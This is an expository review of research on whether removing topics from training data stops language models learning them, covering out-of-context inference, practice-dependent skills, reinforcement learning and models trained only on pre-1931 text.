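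These experiments show that removing every explicit statement of a fact doesn't always stop a model from learning it. But the conditions were quite favorable. In principle, about three exact distances are enough to locate a city on a globe, and GPT-3.5 was given thousands of statements. Each fine-tuning set also covered one narrow task, whereas clues in pretraining data are scattered among huge numbers of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought this scattering would probably make the inference harder, although the greater variety of pretraining data might help. They judged the models of 2024 unlikely to piece together hazardous knowledge this way.

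GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where both were tested. On Locations, its average distance error was about 180 km, against about 280 km for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was not trained on Functions because of the cost. The comparison covers only two models, whose training may have differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it suggests that the ability grows as models improve.

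Later experiments have used similar methods to study behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reuses Locations and Functions, along with a task that Betley and colleagues designed. In that task, a model trains on choices between a risky and a safe option, neither labelled as such, and then has to identify its own attitude to risk.

### Several steps without written reasoning

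Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation, such as rain from a wet lawn. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could do this when the possible explanations were in its training data and not in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The fine-tuning data contained 300 questions and answers about each chatbot but no examples of the chatbots talking.

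The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples, and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. It failed to infer the other two names, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's style. GPT-4o mini failed to infer any of the three names.

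In a further experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model already trained on the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while one that hadn't been took all seven, so the descriptions made the behaviour easier to learn. It is less clear that the model had inferred which chatbot it was imitating, because it called itself Axolotl less and less often after the second round. They suggest that it may simply have been forgetting its earlier training.

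A harder problem is chaining facts from separate documents. Suppose one document names a novel's author and another gives the author's birthplace. To say where the novel's author was born, a model that can't write anything down has to recall the author's name, then use it to recall the town. Imran and colleagues summarise studies by Hu, Wang, Yang and their colleagues, which found that models struggle with such questions. Models do better when they have to reason from only one fact in the training data, and larger models do better still.

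Treutlein and colleagues' food questions are a partial exception, since the model had to connect the label to the country and then the country to the food. But it had learned which foods go with which countries in pretraining, probably from a great many documents, and it only had to choose an answer from a list.

Written reasoning removes much of this difficulty. Once a model has written down the author's name, the name is part of its input, and the second step is an ordinary question. Results on unwritten chains are therefore weak evidence of what a model can work out when it can write out its reasoning. They matter more for monitoring, because nobody can read an inference that the model never writes down.

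These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier. They are good evidence that models can recover some facts from indirect clues, but they don't show how well current models can do it.

### Rebuilding and inventing

One objection is that rebuilding a removed subject is a form of innovation, and that language models are bad at innovation. If so, a filter would work in practice even if the subject follows from what remains.

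This objection depends on how good models are at a particular time, so it can't give developers a lasting guarantee. It may also overstate the difficulty. The first person to make a sundial didn't know it was possible, but training on a novel in which a character consults one gives a model that information, along with what a sundial is for and roughly what it looks like. In the materials experiment described earlier, even a fairly small model sometimes produced the exact formula of a newly recorded material, although the researchers had to check its answers.

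An argument on the other side is that people have already worked out every existing technology, including the dangerous ones, so a sufficiently capable model could do it again from first principles. But people used experiments as well as reasoning, including in weapons programmes, and the results gave them new data. In the earlier notation, some of the information came through feedback, B, and was not in D.

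The gravitational constant, G, is a harmless example of a value that doesn't follow from any known principle. It sets the strength of gravity between any two masses. Henry Cavendish made it possible to calculate G by measuring the tiny pull between metal balls. The computational physicist who writes as titotal says the equipment Cavendish needed included a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance that twisted in response to the force, and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

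Now suppose a filter removes every statement of G from a model's training data. Any encyclopedia would still give the Earth's mass M (5.97 × 10²⁴ kg), its radius R (6.37 × 10⁶ m) and the acceleration g of a falling object (9.81 m/s²). Since g = GM/R²,

G = gR²/M = 9.81 × (6.37 × 10⁶)² ÷ (5.97 × 10²⁴) ≈ 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹,

in standard units, which is the accepted value. A model can do this in one line because experiments like Cavendish's are what gave us the Earth's mass. If the filter also removed that mass, and every other figure that depends on such an experiment, the model could still calculate the product GM, but no amount of reasoning would separate G from M.

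The argument that a model can rebuild this knowledge because humans once worked it out is partly right. A model has an advantage over the first inventors because it starts with the published results of many of their experiments. That advantage doesn't extend to results that were never published, or that the filter removed along with everything calculated from them.

### Three frames of a falling apple

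People disagree about how much an extremely capable reasoner could learn from very little data. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that it could learn a great deal, using a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and the changes turn out to encode a grid of about four million bits. After years of analysis, the two main surviving theories are that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. By the fifth grid, physicists know more or less what they will see.

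Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple, a superintelligence would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might consider Newton's theory more likely. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit to how much a reasoner can learn from data, since it can't expect one bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks people are far from reaching it. Reaching it would take a reasoner that considered every hypothesis a computer could express, gave more weight to simpler ones and updated them all on each new bit.

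In a 2023 essay, titotal replied that the frames fit too many theories. The apple could be accelerating downwards because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or objects naturally accelerate until something stops them. Newton's theory requires an unseen mass about 25 orders of magnitude larger than anything in the picture. If simpler explanations are more likely, a reasoner that had never heard of the Earth would rank Newton's theory below the others.

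This is underdetermination, and it can be severe. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, it pulls an apple that falls one metre near the Earth's surface about 3 parts in 10 million harder at the bottom than at the top. If it weakens with the cube, the figure is about 5 parts in 10 million. No webcam can detect the difference. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard.

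Once the first twenty frames have established that the apple accelerates steadily, more frames would add almost nothing. An observation for which the theories predict different results would be more useful. To choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories, astronomers had to measure a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight near the sun during an eclipse. titotal also says that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory.

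Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity reasonably likely, but his wording also allows for it to be one item on a very long list. Mathematics alone can produce such a list. Yudkowsky notes that Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it. But a model can't do much with the right answer until something picks it out from the list. Yudkowsky's own story supports titotal here, because years of thought by brilliant people left two theories, and it took new data to decide between them.

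Better reasoning reduces the amount of data needed. If eight equally likely theories remain, three well-chosen experiments with yes-or-no results could identify the right one. A weaker reasoner left with a thousand theories would need about ten. A language model is also in a much better position than the machine with the webcam, because it has been trained on physics textbooks. Underdetermination mostly affects details that its general knowledge leaves open, such as the baking time in a new oven.

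### The cost of simulation

A model may also know all the relevant laws and still be unable to calculate what they imply. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner has infinite computing power and can simulate every possible universe with simple physics, but real reasoners can't. Describing the exact quantum state of 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, in general takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations. These work very well for some problems and badly for others, and it often takes an experiment to find out which.

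In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires starting measurements about a thousand times as precise. The two limits combine here, because the model needs both more data and more computation. Finzi and colleagues note that a limited observer can still learn something useful about a chaotic system, such as how often it is in each kind of state. For weather, this would be like knowing a region's climate without being able to predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next month.

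AlphaZero didn't face either limit, because the rules of chess are complete and a computer can play a game with very little computation. The laws of physics determine how a cake will rise in the new oven, given the exact state of the oven and the batter, but nobody knows that state, and no computer could simulate it molecule by molecule. Baking one cake would show how it rises, and would take less than an hour.

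## The view that skills also depend on practice in the data

A model may know every principle a task requires and still do the task badly, because its training data contains few examples of anyone doing it. Ryle's chess pupil had the same problem. On the third view, a model gets its skills from the procedures people carry out in its training data. It can apply these procedures to new cases and combine them, but it can't learn a procedure without examples to build on.

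There is some reason to expect this, because pretraining keeps whatever improves prediction. Learning a procedure that people carry out in millions of documents, such as carrying a digit in addition, improves prediction in all of them. If a textbook describes a procedure that nobody in the data uses, learning to follow it barely improves prediction, so the model may learn only to repeat the description. On this view, a model could still design the sundial from the previous section, but only because its data includes a lot of worked trigonometry.

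### Common and rare versions of the same task

If skill comes from practice, a model should do better at a common task than at a rare one that is no harder. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common in web text. Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13. The researchers gave the model the shift and an example, then asked it to decode a message. The results below are for GPT-4.

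| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | "Boar Etruscan" | 13% |

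The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Boar Etruscan, which the researchers invented, is Pig Latin with the ending -uv instead of -ay.

Sorting numbers served as a check. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%.

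A system that decoded messages by counting along the alphabet would find a shift of 2 about as easy as a shift of 1 or 3. GPT-4 had probably learned separate letter pairings for the common shifts. When these failed, it tended to write likely text instead. Given a message with a shift of 12 that decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

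McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The gap between common and rare versions of a task almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters. But the gap returned on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with i, o1 was again clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote much longer reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks.

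These results fit the third view fairly well. A rare cipher breaks down into common steps, such as counting along the alphabet, and a model that writes out the steps can use the practice it already has with them. The results also show how quickly a report of a particular failure can become outdated.

### Long chains of steps

A problem can also be unfamiliar because it needs more steps than most, even if each step is routine. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied this with multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer.

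They then fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems up to a fixed size. It was almost perfect on new problems within that range and failed on larger ones. Adding the written working to each training example didn't help with larger problems, and neither did training long after the scores had stopped rising, which cost about $90,000 for two runs. The parts of a calculation had usually appeared more often in the training data when GPT-3 got the answer right than when it got it wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was largely matching pieces of calculations it had seen and had not learned a general method.

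They also gave a theoretical reason for long calculations to fail. Suppose a model gets each of n steps wrong with probability ε, and its errors are independent. Let c be the highest chance that it reaches the right answer despite an error. Then

chance of success ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ + c × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

If the model gets 99% of steps right and c is close to zero, it will complete about 37% of 100-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks.

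The argument holds only if the model doesn't detect its mistakes. A model that checks its work and corrects errors can do much better than the formula allows, and one that can run a program doesn't have to do the multiplication itself. The fine-tuning result is better evidence for the third view, because the model had plenty of practice and its skill extended little beyond it.

### Translation that nobody planned to teach

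Some abilities that seem to appear without practice have examples in the training data. Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, could translate between languages although its developers had never deliberately given it translations to learn from. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations in PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training data. They split the data into documents and parts of documents, and found that 1.4% of these contained text in both English and another language. At least 0.34% contained a sentence along with its translation. PaLM had trained on more than 30 million translated pairs covering English and 44 other languages.

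To see how much the pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on data from which they had removed various kinds of text. Each time, they replaced the removed text with other text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

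| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only about 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them lowered the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model's score fell by less than a tenth. With five examples in the prompt, removing the translations lowered the smaller model's score from 14.8 to 8.9 and the larger model's from 30.4 to 27.4.

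So PaLM's ability to translate depended partly on unplanned practice, but the larger model needed much less of it. Even after training on text filtered to keep only English, it could translate into English from languages that use the Latin alphabet. This may be because these languages share many words with English, or because the filter missed some foreign text, which Briakou and colleagues accept is likely.

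In translation out of English, by contrast, removing all the non-English text lowered the larger model's score from 26.5 to 4.9 for a group of languages that includes Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The model had five examples in the prompt, and the scores are on a similar scale that compares strings of letters. The first view would predict this drop, because most of a language's vocabulary is arbitrary, and a model can't work out the Russian word for "spoon" from practice in other languages.

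### How reasoning draws on documents

The most direct way to find out what a model learned from a text is to remove the text and retrain the model, but doing this separately for millions of documents would take far too much computation. Ruis and colleagues, whose study of factual and mathematical questions is described in the first section, instead used influence functions to estimate the effect of removing a document.

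The method asks what would happen if one document counted slightly more in training. Let L(x, θ) be the model's prediction error on document x when its weights are θ. Training looks for the weights that make the average error over N documents as small as possible. Now give document x an extra weight of ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ).

For a very small ε, calculus gives the resulting change in the weights without any retraining. If f measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer, the document's influence on that answer is

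influence = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*).

Here ∇L and ∇f are the directions in which the document's error and the answer's likelihood increase fastest. H describes how sharply the total error curves in each direction, so it determines how far the weights move. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

H is too large to calculate for a model with billions of weights, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. To check the approximation, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, removed the documents with the highest influence and trained it again. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

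They scored the documents in their sample, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope questions. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, a single document also usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. Documents that gave the formula for a slope, or a program to calculate it, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

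Factual answers therefore seem to depend on specific documents, while reasoning draws a little from each of many documents that show a similar procedure. However, in the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly bigger share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts, though Ruis and colleagues say this could be noise. They also sampled only a small part of the training data, so more important documents could lie outside the sample, but they think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so clearly relevant.

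A developer who wants to remove a skill should be able to weaken it by removing nearly all the examples of its procedure from the training data, because the skill depends on them. But deleting a few documents will not do much, because many others show the same procedure, including some on different subjects. The PaLM experiment is consistent with this, since the larger model could still translate after almost all the translations were removed from its training data.

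A user can also supply a procedure in the prompt. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, extracted 32 million short descriptions from reasoning models' solutions, each explaining how to tackle a particular kind of subproblem. They let three open-weight models look up relevant descriptions while working on mathematics, science and coding problems. With the larger of two computing budgets, this improved accuracy by 19.5% on average over no retrieval. The gain was 8.9% over no retrieval with the same amount of computation, which is the fairer comparison. Retrieving ordinary documents often helped reasoning models little, and sometimes made them worse. So a description in the prompt can help with procedures as well as with concepts like the tiger, though these models had already had a lot of practice following such descriptions.

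### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Reinforcement learning could in principle avoid the need for examples, because the model learns from its own attempts. But a rise in the model's scores is hard to interpret. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

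pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose p is 2% before training and 60% afterwards. The improvement looks large with one attempt, but with 128 attempts the original model already had a 92% chance of solving the problem, so training has mostly made it more reliable. If p had been zero before training, no number of attempts would have helped, and any success afterwards would be new. A large k therefore comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all.

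Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems that a model solved on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share it could solve in 256 attempts. Training seems to have made the model concentrate on methods that often worked and drop others that worked occasionally.

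Many attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in one set of school mathematics questions. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one solution with sound reasoning. Coding tests, where a lucky guess is much less likely, showed the same pattern.

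Distillation, which means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised the score at every number of attempts. The third view predicts this, because distillation gives the model examples of procedures it may not have had before.

One reply is that reinforcement learning needs more time. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. When they gave the model 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8, its pass@k improved slightly, but the original model still overtook it. They also suggested that models might learn new methods by acting in an environment over many turns, which their experiments did not include. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what the much larger training runs of 2026 can do.

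### Learning to combine skills

Another reply is that a new combination of old skills is a new skill. A model that can apply functions f and g separately might learn to calculate f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning.

Evidence suggests that models also need practice at combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but they usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, but that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

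Once a model has some practice at combining skills, it can go further than its examples. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems where the second requires the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 74% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 46% after reinforcement learning on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle larger sets of numbers and arrangements of operations that they had not seen in training, though some arrangements remained harder than others with the same number of levels.

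*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) tested what happens when a useful method is missing, in a more controlled experiment. The problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 that wraps round at 11, with each number replaced by an arbitrary symbol. In half the problems, the model had a starting number and had to carry out a list of operations. In the other half, it had the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards is the natural method for the first kind and working backwards for the second, but either method can solve both.

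Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions that worked forwards, solutions that worked backwards, or a mixture of the two. Each copy then solved about 80% of short problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems raised the mixed model's score to at least 95%, because it learned which method suited each problem. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither found the missing method, although it would have raised their scores. Reinforcement learning did make the models more accurate at applying known methods over more steps, and the researchers regard learning to combine steps as a case of this. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might have found the missing method.

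### How little practice is enough

These experiments started from models whose pretraining data the researchers hadn't chosen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models (100 million parameters) entirely on artificial arithmetic word problems. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct.

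In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on these but did not raise its pass@128, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. But when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, its pass@128 rose both on these and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where it had scored almost zero. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not work as well. If all attempts at a problem fail, they get the same grade, and the model has nothing to learn from.

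Reinforcement learning can add ability, but only just beyond what the model can already do. Zhang and colleagues argue that this largely reconciles the results of Yue and colleagues with those of Yuan and colleagues. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and coding, which pretraining data covers heavily. Yuan and colleagues, who found that models can learn new skills by composing old ones, used synthetic tasks that pretraining data barely covers.

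They also measured how much earlier practice a model needs. Two word problems can have the same arithmetic but different settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. The researchers pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, and added varying amounts of the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second setting. Half of the later reinforcement learning used the second setting. When that setting had made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to it. With 1%, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations.

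The 1% figure is not a safe threshold for a filter. If it refers to tokens, it is about 100 million of the 10 billion in pretraining, and the same amount would be only 0.01% of a trillion-token data set. Nobody knows whether the share or the absolute amount matters more. A large model has also been trained on text about many other settings, so it might need less exposure. Still, a failure with no exposure is good evidence that practice on the same arithmetic in other settings isn't always enough, at least for a small model.

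### What the newest models can and cannot show

Frontier models now do research-level mathematics, which is far harder than the multiplication and ciphers that GPT-4 failed at in 2023. So those failures don't show that language models are unable to reason through many steps. But the recent successes don't refute the third view, which is about where the skills came from.

If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, it can't have retrieved the proof from its training data. It may still have combined methods from thousands of other proofs, as mathematicians often do. Its developer may also have trained it on many similar problems, with a program checking each attempt. Or reinforcement learning may have led it to a method that no document describes, which would count against the third view. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to search the pretraining data and know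 which problems the developer used later in training. Companies rarely disclose either for their leading models.

Comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement learning would help, but outsiders usually can't get the earlier model. Even if they could, they could not tell whether an ability it already had came from examples in the data or from out-of-context reasoning. Researchers can answer such questions more directly by training a model on data they know lacks a skill, such as text from before anyone wrote computer programs.

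## What models trained only on old text can and cannot do

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Text from before 1931 doesn't mention nuclear fission or the Second World War, and it contains almost no computer programming. The closest thing to programming is probably Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on a calculating machine that nobody had built. A date cutoff removes whole fields at once, including passing mentions of them, whereas a developer who filters modern text by subject has to judge every document and will miss some. Researchers also know from the historical record which facts and skills the model should lack, so they can test it on each.

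*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers. This approach would, however, be much cheaper than training a model only on old text.

The main drawback of a cutoff is that it also removes modern English, modern subjects and the clean digital text that other models train on. When a vintage model fails at a task, any of these gaps could be the reason.

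### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter vintage model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a twin with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

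The two models did about equally well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. The twin was clearly better on tests of knowledge, but removing the questions that made no sense from the perspective of 1930 roughly halved the gap.

The first view predicts that talkie would do badly on those questions, since many of the answers were unknown in 1930. The numeracy result fits the third view, because old books and newspapers contain plenty of arithmetic to learn from.

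Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain some of the remaining gap. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to read scans of printed pages, and it made many mistakes. In controlled tests with the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads scans more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, so the training text is no longer purely old. The comparison with the twin therefore measures the effect of bad transcription as well as the cutoff.

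To see how well talkie anticipated later events, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. For each one they calculated

surprise = −log₂ p(description) ÷ length in bytes,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the exact text, and a byte is about one character. Surprise increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

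Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern in other vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They tested the models on descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The vintage models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs, while that of Llama 3.1, a modern model from Meta, stayed roughly flat, so descriptions of recent events aren't harder for every model to predict. But the measure doesn't separate new facts from new words. The word "television" in a description would raise a 1913 model's surprise even if the model could have predicted the event.

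### How much of the gap is language

Luo and colleagues also gave several vintage and modern models the same multiple-choice tests. The two ARC tests contain school science questions, and in HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
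| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

On these figures, talkie is only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with an eighth as many parameters. However, the tests are in modern English, and some HellaSwag questions need knowledge from after the period of talkie's training text. To see how much these problems mattered, Luo and colleagues first removed the questions that needed later knowledge and kept those about activities such as cooking and fishing. This barely changed the scores. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the remaining questions in 1800s prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits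 at the hearth".

The rewriting made a bigger difference. TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. talkie scored 52.3%, not significantly different from its score before the rewriting, but its gap with Qwen3-4B shrank from 15 points to less than 2. Much of what looked like weaker common sense came from unfamiliar wording. The rewriting might also have changed how hard the questions were, though Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this.

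A vintage model may also know something but fail to answer because its developers had no historical examples of a chatbot to train it on. Levine and colleagues made their own examples from old reference books, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's replies, which improved from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. They finished with practice conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Training with a modern grader also led an earlier version, with 7 billion parameters, to write in the style of internet lists.

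Even so, the chat version has trouble understanding what it is asked. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, it struggled with fill-in-the-blank questions. But it did better than other open-weight models and GPT-4o at writing a passage that might have appeared in a given historical context.

### Later text in the training data

A training cutoff keeps out later text only if the documents are dated correctly, and some of talkie's were not. The 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered out later documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later text can get in through a wrong date in a catalogue,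 or through a modern introduction or footnote in an old book.

TypewriterLM was meant to be trained only on text from 1913 or earlier, but it picked up information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the dates in their largest source, which gives one main date for each item. For a journal, this can be the year the series began, so a filter that accepts everything dated 1913 or earlier can also accept volumes published decades later.

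To measure leakage, they described 1,744 events to each model and asked what had happened and when. A modern Gemini model graded the answers, marking one correct if it had the right year and some accurate detail that was not in the question.

| Model | Correct on events before its cutoff | Correct on events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| talkie, base model | 2.9% | 0.0% |
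| TypewriterLM, best version | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 0.0% |

If the year did not have to be right, talkie's chat version was correct on 53.3% of earlier events and 0.9% of later ones.

For TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, the low figures for later events are weaker evidence of small leakage than they appear, because a model that can recall only about 6% of the events in its own period would probably miss most of the leaked ones too. The result for talkie is better evidence that leakage is small, but it doesn't show that there is none.

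Models often fail to recall what was in their training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* includes talkie's prediction that steamships would link London and New York in ten days by 2026. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five.

Leakage matters much more for facts than for skills. A model can learn who was president in 1936 from one footnote, but it seems to need far more examples to learn a skill. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with word problems, even 0.1% of the pretraining data was too little for a skill to carry over to a new setting. A few modern prefaces are therefore unlikely to have taught talkie to program.

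### Writing Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a set of programming problems that are solved by writing short Python functions. They used vintage models trained with increasing amounts of computation and paired each with a modern model of the same design. Every prompt included a few other randomly chosen Python functions as examples. They scored the models by pass@100.

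The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with more computation. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small edits to a program in the prompt.

The most interesting success was a shift cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a shift of 5, and asked for a function to decode it. If the letters have positions p from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z", the encoding function calculates

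(p + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, so that the alphabet wraps round. The letter "x" is at position 23, and 23 + 5 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 2. So "x" becomes "c". talkie copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus:

(p − 5) mod 26.

For "c" this gives 2 − 5 = −3, which wraps round to 23, and the message has its "x" back.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. A random change to one character would almost never produce a working decoder, which gives their interpretation some support. But undoing an addition by subtracting is common in old arithmetic books, and the example program supplied all the Python. talkie also had 100 attempts, so it didn't have to succeed reliably. The result looks like a small case of an old skill carrying over to a new subject, much as the third view predicts.

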